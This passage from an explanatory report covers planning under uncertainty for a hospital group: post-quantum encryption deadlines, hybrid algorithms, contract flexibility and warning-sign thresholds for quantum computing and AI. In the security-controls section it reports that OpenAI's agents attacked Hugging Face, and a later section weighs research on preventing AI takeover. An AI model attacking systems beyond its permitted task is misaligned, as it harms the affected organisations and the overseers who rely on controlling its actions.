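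The speed of much of this work will depend on suppliers. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) points out that an organisation may have to wait for vendors to update their products, and then check that the new versions work with its other systems. During the inventory, the group should get a date for these updates from every important supplier, so that it can look for alternatives to the slowest ones.

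An organisation should also avoid having to repeat this work. In a system with crypto-agility, an application requests encryption and a central policy determines the method. Changing the method then means changing the policy instead of rewriting every application (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*). Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler suggests judging readiness by how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommended algorithms change (MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*).

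The last step is to switch off the old methods. A forger can use a fake RSA or elliptic-curve signature on any system that still accepts them, no matter how many systems also support the new kind.

### How long migrations take

NIST says earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use in information systems. At that pace, the post-quantum standards published in August 2024 would be in full use between 2034 and 2044. On Gershteyn and Alber's curve, the chance of a CRQC by 2044 is about 42%.

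The hospital group's plan to finish in 2032 is therefore ambitious. One organisation can move faster than a whole industry, particularly once its suppliers sell suitable products, but a six-year plan leaves little room for a supplier that is three years late.

Gershteyn and Alber are more optimistic about cryptocurrencies. In their model, Bitcoin and Ethereum finish migrating in about 2029–2031 if they start promptly in 2026. Even if a quantum computer arrives early, the migration finishes too late only in the case where it starts around 2033. But these dates are projections for a migration that hasn't happened. Their survey of the 20 largest cryptocurrencies found none that was fully post-quantum in its main way of signing payments. They consider agreement among users a bigger obstacle than the technology.

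Few organisations have made much progress in replacing their encryption. *Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 5% of enterprises have a formal transition plan. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office found in October 2026 that federal agencies were not adequately prepared and had not, for example, fully identified their vulnerable systems.

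Web traffic has switched to post-quantum key exchange much faster. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic on its network used it. A few companies control most browsers and large servers, so they can update both ends of a connection without their users doing anything. A hospital's public website can benefit from this while its scanners, pumps and private links remain unchanged.

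### Deadlines as of December 2026

The American executive order sets dates for the federal government's most sensitive systems, and NIST's road map of 27 October sets them for everything that follows NIST standards. NIST will "deprecate" the old public-key methods after 2030, which means owners may still use them but must accept the risk. It will disallow them after 2035. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* describes the separate rules for national security systems.

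The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish migrating to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. The EU's June 2025 road map asked member states to begin by the end of 2026 and to protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* (GSMA, 2026) lists the dates for Australia and Canada. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have milestones for critical government systems between 2028 and 2030, and that three technology companies have chosen 2029 for their full migration.

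| Who set the date | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Most sensitive federal systems | Key exchange by end of 2030; signatures by end of 2031 |
| NIST | All users of its standards | Old methods deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| US national security policy | New commercial products for national security systems | Support for PQC from 2027 |
| US national security policy | Older national security systems that can't run PQC | Phased out by 2030 |
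| UK NCSC | Large organisations | Plan by 2028; finish by 2035 |
| EU | Member states | Start by end of 2026; high-risk uses by end of 2030 |
| Australia | Government guidance | Finish by 2030 |
| Canada | Government guidance | Begin introducing PQC in 2025–26 |
| Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft | Their own systems | 2029 |

Some American deadlines may soon move earlier. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up immediately. The next day NIST (2026) urged all organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with critical and high-risk systems. Biometric Update reports that NIST will publish a faster schedule for retiring the old methods but has given no new dates. A planner should treat 2030 and 2035 as the latest dates NIST is likely to set.

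A private hospital group in the United States may have no legal deadline. The executive order sets none for operators of critical infrastructure that are not government contractors, according to Mondaq's *The Next Frontier Of Quantum Innovation* (2026). For contractors, the order directs regulators to propose a rule requiring compliance with NIST's standards by the end of 2030, though it doesn't define which contractors the rule would cover. The order will affect even an exempt hospital, because many of its suppliers also sell to the government.

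### A deadline is a safety margin

A 2030 deadline is set early because a CRQC might arrive sooner than expected and because large projects often run late. It doesn't mean that the government expects a CRQC in 2030. On Gershteyn and Alber's curve, the chance of one by then is less than 10%.

The hospital group can set its own deadline in the same way. If it will accept a 10% chance that a CRQC arrives before it has replaced its signatures, it has to finish by 2032 on the same curve. If its large computer projects usually run two years late, it should aim for 2030. By the Global Risk Institute's figures, even 2030 might be too late, in which case the group would have to accept more risk or spend more to finish sooner.

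No deadline can do the same for secrets, because anything an attacker copies before an agency migrates stays vulnerable. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 federal deadline "too late. Way too late" because of this threat, known as harvest now, decrypt later, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. The deadline for key exchange is actually the end of 2030, but her objection applies to that date too. If a link carries data that must stay secret for 25 years, the hospital should replace its encryption as soon as it can do so safely.

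### The case for waiting

Hospitals face more immediate threats than quantum computers, including ransomware. An attacker may also be able to steal patient records from a badly protected database now, without waiting for a quantum computer that may be decades away.

The 60% figure also applies only to records that an attacker captures. If the chance of capture is 5% (an illustrative figure), the chance that a record is both captured and readable in time falls to 3%. The attacker must then decide that the record is worth the machine time. Modern connections usually create a new key for each session, so each run of the machine recovers only one session. At 18 minutes a run, the time in Google's estimate for fast hardware, one machine could break about 29,000 sessions a year, which may be fewer than a large hospital group opens in a day.

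These are good reasons to protect the most valuable links first, but they do little to justify leaving those links unchanged. Key exchange can often be changed with a software update, which costs far less than replacing hundreds of devices. An attacker who has taken the trouble to record traffic between a hospital and its archive has probably also chosen which sessions to break.

Waiting makes more sense for devices the hospital group already owns. Suppose forged signatures would cost the group £20 million. On Gershteyn and Alber's curve, a three-year delay raises the chance of a CRQC before the migration ends by about six percentage points, which adds £1.2 million to the expected loss. With the Global Risk Institute's figures, the increase is 10 to 17 points, which adds £2 million to £3.4 million. The group could reasonably wait if replacing devices at the end of their normal lives would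 save more than the delay adds to the expected loss.

Some people doubt that a CRQC will ever exist. Someone convinced by Gil Kalai's argument about correlated errors might put the chance at 5%, in which case replacing hardware early would rarely be worth the price. But they would have to be quite sure of the argument. Under the hardware model behind Gershteyn and Alber's curve, the chance of a machine is almost zero by 2035 but about 40% by 2050, which is within the secrecy period of a record sent today. Sceptics will also have to pay for migration eventually, because suppliers will stop supporting methods that NIST disallows, so waiting would only change when they pay and perhaps how much.

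### What if the new methods fail?

The new methods are young, which is the best argument against haste. In 2022, researchers used ordinary computers to break SIKE, a key-exchange method that had reached the late stages of NIST's competition. In July 2026, Claude helped weaken HAWK, another candidate. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

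The attack is "asymptotically" faster than earlier ones, meaning that the computation it needs grows more slowly as keys get larger. Such an attack can still be slower at every key size people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes in NIST's standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are themselves far from practical.

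NIST says it remains confident in its standards. Anthropic also considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key methods, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Such lattices have a repeating pattern that keeps keys short, and the attack exploits that kind of pattern. The review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will ever matter at practical sizes.

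The new attack on lattices is a reason to plan for another change of algorithm, but a weak reason to keep RSA and elliptic curves. They are already vulnerable to a known quantum attack that needs far less computing than the lattice attack. The review group therefore recommends continuing the migration, using the highest security level each application can support.

A hybrid key exchange reduces the risk further by combining an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. It also requires more computing and adds complexity. NIST permits hybrids and compares them to two padlocks on one door. If someone had combined SIKE with elliptic curves in 2022, the elliptic curves would still have protected their data after SIKE failed.

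A hybrid helps more when the secret must last only a few years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody finds a flaw in ML-KEM by 2051 that ordinary computers can exploit in practice, and that this is independent of progress in quantum hardware. A record sent today under ML-KEM alone then has a 10% chance of becoming readable by 2051. With a hybrid, the attacker also needs a CRQC. If the chance of one by 2051 is 60%, the risk falls to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. The gain is modest because the elliptic-curve half will probably fail within those 25 years anyway. For a secret that must last only until 2032, the elliptic-curve half cuts the risk from a flaw in ML-KEM by about nine-tenths, because the chance of a CRQC by then is only about 10%.

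If the flaw can be exploited only with a quantum computer, as with Anthropic's attack, adding elliptic curves doesn't help, because the same machine would break them too. Protecting against that case requires two post-quantum methods based on different mathematics, which the review group also encourages. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* reports that in 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup to ML-KEM. Le and colleagues list two more cautious options that German and French agencies have signalled they would accept. One is FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, and Anthropic's other three papers increased confidence in that kind of lattice. The other is Classic McEliece, whose public keys can exceed a megabyte.

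Keys of that size would be impractical for a heart monitor, but not for the few links that carry the hospital group's entire archive. On most other connections, the group could use ML-KEM in a hybrid with elliptic curves and make sure it can replace either algorithm quickly.

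## Making commitments while the date of AGI is unknown

The hospital group can prepare for a CRQC by replacing its public-key encryption, which should take about six years. No single measure would prepare it for AGI. The effect of AGI on an employer could range from cheaper billing to the end of most office jobs, and AGI will probably take over some kinds of work years before others. Mosca's inequality has no equivalent for AGI because nobody can say what preparation would involve or how long it would take.

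A planner can still work out how hard each commitment would be to reverse. The hospital group can end a trial of AI scheduling software within a month, so it can decide whether to run one without a view on when AGI will arrive. A ten-year contract, a new office building or the closure of a training programme would bind the group for much longer, so the date matters for those decisions.

### A ten-year contract

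Suppose the group wants a company to handle its billing, appointments and records for ten years. A fixed contract costs 100, in any unit of money. A flexible one, which the group can reduce or cancel, costs 108, with the extra 8 due at the start. If AI can do most of this work within four years, the group will still owe 60 on the fixed contract for the last six years. AI and the people who supervise it would cost only 20 over that time, so the fixed contract wastes 40. These figures are illustrative.

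If p is the chance of broad automation within four years, the flexible contract is cheaper on average when

p × 40 > 8, or p > 8/40 = 20%

The group therefore only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 20%, which doesn't require a date or a precise probability.

That can still be a hard judgement. Kokotajlo's curve, moved two years later to allow time for a system to go on sale, gives a 28% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. If the slow view gives 5%, the average is about 17%, which makes the fixed contract slightly better. But after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Using 50% as the fast view raises the average to about 28%, which makes the flexible contract better. Neither forecast is specifically about hospital billing, which AI may be able to handle well before it can do every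 office job, though hospitals may be slow to adopt it.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making tests a plan against many possible futures instead of choosing the best plan for the most likely one. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study by the American research institute RAND, developed the method for decisions under "deep uncertainty". Deep uncertainty means that people don't know, or can't agree on, how the main causes interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad each would be, and all three are uncertain for AGI.

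The planners first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success, and how these might be connected. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds to millions of scenarios and looks for those in which the plan does badly. The planners revise the plan and repeat the test. A robust plan does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of scenarios.

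RAND demonstrated the method on global economic development and the environment. The researchers rejected several strategies before arriving at one that set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, within a limit on cost. They then asked a group of experts to invent surprises and tested the strategy against those too.

The hospital group can do a small version by hand. The table shows how much it would gain or lose by choosing the flexible contract over the fixed one, depending on when automation arrives and how much of the remaining cost automation saves.

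| Share of remaining cost saved | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 7 years | Not within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0 | −2 | −5 | −8 |
| One-third | +19 | +12 | +2 | −8 |
| Two-thirds | +45 | +32 | +12 | −8 |

The flexible contract loses money if automation saves little or comes very late, but it never loses more than 8. It also pays off in some cases that the 20% test doesn't cover, such as automation after seven years. Knowing where the contract does badly may help the group find a better one. For example, the group could offer a smaller premium in return for a share of whatever the contractor saves by using AI.

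The method can mislead when people count the scenarios, because the totals depend on which scenarios are included. The flexible contract is better in six of the twelve cases, worse in five and equal in one, but adding a column for automation after one year would give it three more wins, and adding one for nine years would give it three more losses. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a similar concern, asking whether robust plans seem attractive only because people implicitly assign probabilities to the scenarios, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They also question whether planners should aim for "good enough" when they could look for the best plan and count robustness among its merits.

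The test also misses any problem that nobody included in it. For example, a new law requiring a person to approve every hospital bill could greatly reduce the savings from automation.

### Real options

The economist Stewart Myers introduced the term "real options" in 1977, by analogy with financial options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at an agreed price. The flexible contract is a real option because the group pays 8 for the right to cancel.

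Waiting can also make sense when an investment looks profitable today. Suppose a new administrative building costs 50 and is worth 90 to the group if it still needs most of its office staff, but 20 if it doesn't. With a 70% chance of needing them, the building is worth 69 on average, so building now gains 19. The group could also spend 5 on renting space for two years, then build only if it still needs the staff. If it knows by then whether it will need them, the average gain is 0.7 × (90 − 50) − 5, or 23.

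The extra 4 depends on the group learning something during those two years. If it knows no more at the end than it did at the start, it will build anyway, and the gain falls to 14. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of finding out in time is better than 5 in 9, or about 56%. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the event itself, which is a reason to doubt that the group will find out in time. The group might still learn enough about its own office work, which is a much narrower question.

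People can also overvalue an option by assuming they will use it. Managers may keep a contract they should cancel, because cancelling means reorganising a department. If there were only a two-thirds chance that they would cancel when they should, the chance of automation needed to justify the flexible contract's price would rise from 20% to 30%. The standard formulas for pricing financial options are not much help either, because they rely on how much a market price moves, and no market price tracks when AI will be able to run a billing office.

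### Minimax regret

In decision theory, regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule that needs no probabilities.

If automation comes within four years, the flexible contract costs 108 − 40, or 68, so choosing the fixed one causes a regret of 32. Otherwise, choosing the flexible one causes a regret of 8. The table also shows what happens if the true waste is only 20, less than the group estimated.

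| Waste if automation comes early | Contract | Regret if it comes within four years | Regret if it doesn't | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Fixed | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 40 | Flexible | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | Fixed | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 20 | Flexible | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Minimax regret favours the flexible contract in both cases. Comparing average costs gives a different answer in each, because halving the waste doubles the break-even probability to 40% (8/20). With a 28% chance of automation, the group should buy flexibility if the waste would be 40 but not if it would be 20. It may therefore learn more by checking how much AI could save in its billing office than by reading another forecast of AGI.

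The rule is misleading when one outcome is much less likely than the other. With two options and two outcomes, it always gives the same answer as assuming the outcomes are equally likely. Under this rule, the group would choose the flexible contract even if the chance of early automation were 1%, and would pay 8 for an average saving of 0.4.

Adding an option that nobody should choose can also change the answer. Suppose the waste is 20 and another supplier offers a contract for 94, with penalties that raise the cost to 114 if automation comes early. Its largest regret is 26, so the rule does not select it. But if automation does not come early, the new contract is the cheapest choice, 14 below the flexible contract and 6 below the fixed one. The largest regrets become 14 for the flexible contract and 12 for the fixed one, so the rule now selects the fixed contract, even though neither of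 the two has changed. For this reason, minimax regret works best as a check on how bad a mistake could be, after the group has removed options it would never accept.

### What organisations have gained from AI so far

The estimate that automation would save 40 assumes that the hospital group could use capable AI to lower its costs. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 respondents, conducted by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, that suggests this is difficult. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were using AI agents beyond the trial stage in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

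Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before. 6% reported a large effect on profit.

Jobs have also changed less than people expected. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. The surveys had different samples, but the 552 people who answered both showed the same pattern. Now 39% expect a reduction in the coming year. If they overestimate by the same proportion as last year's respondents did, about 17% will see one.

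Better-performing organisations differ mainly in how they use AI. Nearly three-quarters of the 6% with large gains had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. The redesign may explain their larger gains, but successful companies may also find it easier to reorganise. The 6% are only 92 respondents, and McKinsey sells advice on such reorganisations.

Software development, where AI is most advanced, shows a similar gap between individual and overall gains. Anthropic's staff reported a much larger gain in their own productivity than METR found in the company's overall rate of progress.

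According to Tinkoff and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. In health care the figure was 39%, though only 47 people answered. A five-year software licence is therefore riskier than it used to be, even if AGI is decades away.

These results are a reason to lower the estimated waste of 40, but only for systems like today's. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, which by most definitions could do whole jobs without employers first redesigning the work around it.

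### Staff, equipment, security and research

Hiring is often easier to reverse than a long contract. If 10% of the hospital group's office staff leave each year, the group can shrink the department by about a third in four years by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. It can therefore keep filling the posts it needs now and reconsider each one when somebody leaves.

Stopping training is much harder to reverse. A group that followed Hinton's advice and stopped training radiologists today would feel the shortage years later, and would then need years to correct it. Shorter courses are a safer investment, because a course that pays back its cost in two years loses money only if AI makes the skill useless before then.

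A less obvious risk of cutting junior jobs is that employers may later run short of experienced staff. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Toby Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from training to a brilliant new graduate, who still lacks the experience that senior jobs need. He guesses that the system could take from six months to 20 years to gain that experience, depending on the job. If he is right, AI could take over much junior work while employers still need experienced people. A hospital that stopped recruiting juniors would eventually run out of people to promote, so it has a reason to keep recruiting some, even if AI can do most of their tasks.

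The group can rent AI models by the month or buy its own computing equipment. Renting may cost more per task, but the group can switch when a better model appears. The group also needs a spending limit, since about one in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had restricted their organisation's use of AI. Either way, it should keep its records in a standard format, because leaving a supplier is hard when no other system can read the data it holds.

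Security controls for AI agents are worth having whatever the date of AGI, because agents are already in use and can do damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The hospital group can give each agent its own account, restrict it to the records it needs, log what it does, and require a person to approve payments or deletions. If these controls cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 50, they are worth buying when the chance of that loss is above 2%. They will become more valuable as the group gives agents more work. In McKinsey's survey, the organisations that gained most from AI were much more likely than others to be working on preventing unauthorised actions by AI systems.

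Research takes years to pay off, so an early AGI could make it useless. If F(t) is the chance that AGI arrives within t years, and a project is worthless unless it finishes first, then

expected value = value if finished in time × (1 − F(t))

In his Forethought essay, Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. A one-year project would have to be worth slightly more than 80% of the book's full value to be the better choice, because there is a small chance that transformative AI arrives before that project is finished too. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

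### Planning for early arrival or for a range of dates

People who work on the risks of AI disagree about how much of their effort to base on the assumption that AGI will arrive soon. Ord thinks governments, universities and charities do too little to prepare for an early date, when society would be least ready. But he suspects that specialists in AI risk focus too much on an early date and neglect work that needs five years or more, such as starting a research field or building an organisation. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, now has more than 10,000 members. He estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done through his own donations alone.

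If AGI arrived later, the world would also be different. By 2035, other companies may lead in AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Such changes would make plans built around today's companies and politicians much less useful.

Critics of the essay accept that the date is uncertain but think most people should concentrate on early arrival. They argue that it's easier to plan for a world that resembles the present, that fewer people are doing the work now, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous, so each contribution matters more. They also expect work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes later, but expect work aimed at later dates to help less if AI comes early. One of these critics puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and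 the latter figure would halve the value of a five-year book project.

Another critic points out that research on problems other than controlling AI will come too late if AI arrives soon, and concludes that people who take early arrival seriously should try to delay it. One objection to preparing for early dates regardless of the consequences is that AI companies can use the belief that AGI is coming soon to justify building it themselves, which may bring it closer.

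Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much people could achieve if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It finds that experts who can immediately start working to prevent AI from taking control probably achieve most if the date is early. Donors to that work probably achieve more if the date is closer to 2035, because new organisations and researchers need time before they can use large sums well. The note tentatively concludes that efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing a small group from seizing power with AI's help, would achieve more if the date is over ten years away.

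One reason is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. The note gives two estimates of how much more valuable this future would be if AGI arrived in 2035 rather than 2027, 29% and 54%. It warns that very fast progress could make it easier for a few people to seize power, but also that a much later date could give authoritarian governments more influence. If the two dates are equally likely, these estimates imply that someone should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by 29% or 54% more than they could with a 2035 date. The note acknowledges that estimates made on another day might have favoured early dates.

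Suppose a year of work aimed at early arrival is worth 3 if AI comes within five years, a year of work aimed at later arrival is worth 1 if it doesn't, and neither is worth anything in the other case. With Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, the expected value is 0.6 for early work and 0.8 for later work. With the critic's 50%, it is 1.5 and 0.5. But if early work is still worth 0.5 when AI comes late, it is ahead even with Ord's probability, by 1.0 to 0.8. Whether the work stays useful can therefore matter as much as the date.

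These figures apply to one more year of work, and each extra year is worth less as more people do the same work. Even someone who expects AGI soon therefore has a reason to want some people working on longer projects. Ord described a similar position to Wiblin in July 2026. He can't rule out AI arriving within nine months but thinks it will probably take much longer, and he wants different people to specialise in preparing for different dates. A hospital group can divide its work the same way, with its IT department preparing for much more capable agents next year while its teaching hospitals train doctors for the 2040s.

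## Choosing warning signs and review dates

A flexible contract is worth its price only if the hospital group notices in time that it should use the flexibility. If managers wait for events, they have to argue about each piece of news as it arrives, when some of them already stand to lose staff or budget. In adaptive planning, the group has that argument earlier, by deciding now what it will do if it observes a specific warning sign and writing down both the sign and the response.

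### Assumptions and pathways

RAND developed one version, assumption-based planning, for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how planners list the assumptions behind a plan and identify which could fail. For each of these, they choose signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption is becoming less safe. They also choose shaping actions, which influence whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. The hospital group's plan assumes that ML-KEM stays secure. A warning from NIST about ML-KEM would be a signpost, and making the algorithm easy to replace is a hedging action.

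The oil company Shell used signposts in this way. It was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices could collapse if relations with the Soviet Union improved and European countries dropped their informal limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore identified Soviet politicians and economists who might lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for their rise. Meanwhile, Shell worked to make the platform cheaper.

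Dutch water planners use a related method. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) assumes that any action may eventually reach a tipping point, where it stops meeting its objectives. It draws the possible actions as lines on a metro-style map, with a terminus where an action stops working and transfer stations where planners can switch to another. In the paper's example, the current policy fails after four years and one possible replacement lasts only about five more. Keeping old signatures on a hospital's existing scanners is a similar stopgap that stops working when a CRQC arrives.

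There is little proof that either method leads to better results. Dewar and colleagues concede that following one plan over time can't show this unless somebody runs a competing plan alongside it.

### How early to set a threshold

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate*, work backwards from the tipping point. The last safe moment to decide is

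latest decision date = date the new measure must work − lead time

Suppose the hospital group needs three years to replace devices that can't accept post-quantum signatures, and reviews the evidence every six months. It may then take 3.5 years from the crossing of a threshold to the end of the work. If the number of well-protected logical qubits in the largest machine doubles every h years, the threshold has to be no higher than

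threshold = number needed for the attack / 2^(3.5/h)

Google's smaller elliptic-curve circuit needs 1,200 logical qubits. The threshold is about 106 if logical qubit counts double every year, 47 if they double every nine months, and 9 if they double every six months. A threshold such as 100 is therefore safe only if growth is fairly slow. If growth might be very fast, no threshold leaves enough time, and the group has to start without waiting for a signal.

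### Four tests for an indicator

A good indicator comes from an independent source, is hard for companies to improve without making real progress, and changes well before the event. The group also needs to have linked it to an action. The number of physical qubits is a poor indicator because a company can raise it by adding low-quality ones. So is the share of a company's code that AI writes, since the company measures that itself. The first public factoring of a 2048-bit number would be almost impossible to fake, but it would come too late.

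Haasnoot and colleagues (2018) add that a signal must convince the people who have to act on it. They distinguish signs of outside change, such as sea level, from signs of performance, such as flood damage. Signs of outside change usually appear earlier, but signs of performance are often more persuasive. The hospital group should therefore follow both METR's time horizons, which are a sign of outside change, and the accuracy of AI in its own billing office, which is a sign of performance.

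The Dutch planners also count alarms for closing a storm barrier, because alarms happen more often than closures and probably give an earlier signal. Similarly, the group could have AI draft bills and count how many of them its staff send unchanged, long before it lets AI send any on its own.

Random variation can set off a false alarm. Suppose the group will act when AI gets 95% of bills right, its true accuracy is 93%, and staff check 100 bills a week. The measured accuracy has a 29% chance of reaching 95% in any one week, and a 98% chance of reaching it at least once in twelve weeks. If the group pools all 1,200 bills from the twelve weeks, the chance of a false alarm is below 1%.

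### Quantum indicators

The thresholds below are proposals, and an organisation with different lead times would need different ones. The longer an action takes, the earlier the warning sign that triggers it.

| Indicator | Value in late 2026 | Threshold | Hospital group's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per logical two-qubit operation | About 7 in 100,000 on Helios, for Clifford gates only | 1 in a million | Work out the cost of replacing devices that can't accept new signatures |
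| Logical qubits in one long computation | 64 on an IBM machine, keeping one run in 2,600 | 50, for a million operations, with errors corrected and no runs discarded | Order the replacements |
| Magic states | About 1 error in 10,000 on Willow, with 8% of attempts passing | 1 error in 10 million, produced while a calculation uses them | Switch off old signatures on every system that accepts new ones |
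| Independent assessment | Six companies in the final stage of DARPA's programme | DARPA confirms that one design works as intended | Isolate devices that still rely on old signatures |
| Smallest published machine for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key | Under 500,000 qubits on a flat grid; about 26,000 atoms for a 10-day attack | Half of either figure | Recalculate the other thresholds |

The first threshold is fairly close. If each increase in code distance cuts the logical error rate by a factor of about 9, as measured on Helios, two more increases would reach it. A pair of logical qubits would then occupy about 242 physical qubits.

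The speed of magic-state production also matters. Babbush and colleagues calculate that breaking an elliptic-curve key in nine minutes would require half a million magic states a second. About 25,000 physical qubits could produce them at that rate on hardware with a one-microsecond cycle, but a machine with a 100-microsecond cycle would need 2.5 million, so slow machines would mainly threaten old keys at first.

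New hardware, as well as new algorithms, could change the last row. Babbush and colleagues say that connecting each superconducting qubit to seven others could bring the requirement near 100,000, although nobody has demonstrated such a chip yet. They also suggest that attacks on elliptic curves may have more room for improvement than attacks on RSA, because researchers have studied them less.

### What DARPA's programme can confirm

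DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than they cost. Companies can receive up to $1 million in Stage A to describe a design, and up to $15 million in Stage B to produce a development plan and identify its risks. In Stage C, they can receive up to $300 million to establish, with government testers, whether the machine can be built as designed and will run as intended. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft and PsiQuantum were in Stage C in October 2026.

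The stages don't rank companies by their progress. Google was in Stage A and Quantinuum in Stage B, although both have published some of the strongest error-correction results. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached Stage C through an earlier programme, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. DARPA also removes a company from its list between contracts, so a missing name doesn't mean the company failed.

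DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. If six companies each had an independent 11% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%. Shared problems, such as a loss of investors, would lower that chance.

A machine that meets DARPA's standard might not be a CRQC. The FeMoco chemistry calculation needs nearly four times as many Toffoli gates as Google's smaller elliptic-curve circuit, so a machine that could run the calculation might be close to breaking keys. A machine that paid for itself on easier problems could be much further from breaking them.

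A US Energy Department competition could provide another independent measurement. The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems* reports that the competition offers $100 million for machines with at least 100 logical qubits, with bonuses for 150 and 200. Entrants' results must be compared with the best ordinary methods, which guards against premature claims of quantum advantage. But only $2.5 million of the planned $215 million comes from the 2026 budget, and the rest depends on Congress.

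### AI indicators

| Indicator | Value in late 2026 | Threshold | Hospital group's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task done at 80% reliability | 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March | 40 hours, measured by METR or a similar body | Sign no contract longer than two years without a break clause |
| Acceleration of AI research | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, or 1.1 to 2.9 by other methods | 3 times at two companies, confirmed by outsiders | Review AI plans monthly |
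| Unsupervised work in the group's own offices | Not yet measured; 25% to 79% on three kinds of research task at OpenAI | 95% of bills correct over twelve weeks | Fill billing vacancies with temporary staff and start redesigning the office |
| Price per finished task | Not yet measured | Half the cost of staff doing it | Use the break clause in the billing contract |

If the 80% horizon doubled every four months, it would reach 40 hours around mid-2027. Neither of the first two rows measures hospital work, so they affect only how the group signs contracts and how often it reviews the evidence. The group changes staffing only when its own figures support the change.

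It can calculate the price per finished task as

price = a + c + (1 − s) × w

where a is what the AI charges for an attempt, c the cost of checking it, s the share of attempts that succeed, and w the cost of having staff do the task. With illustrative values of £0.50, £2, 80% and £10, the price is £4.50. A tenfold cut in the AI's charges would lower it only to £4.05, whereas raising the success rate to 90% would lower it to £3.50. Published prices for AI models are therefore a poor substitute for the group's own measurement.

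### Press releases, saturated tests and moving thresholds

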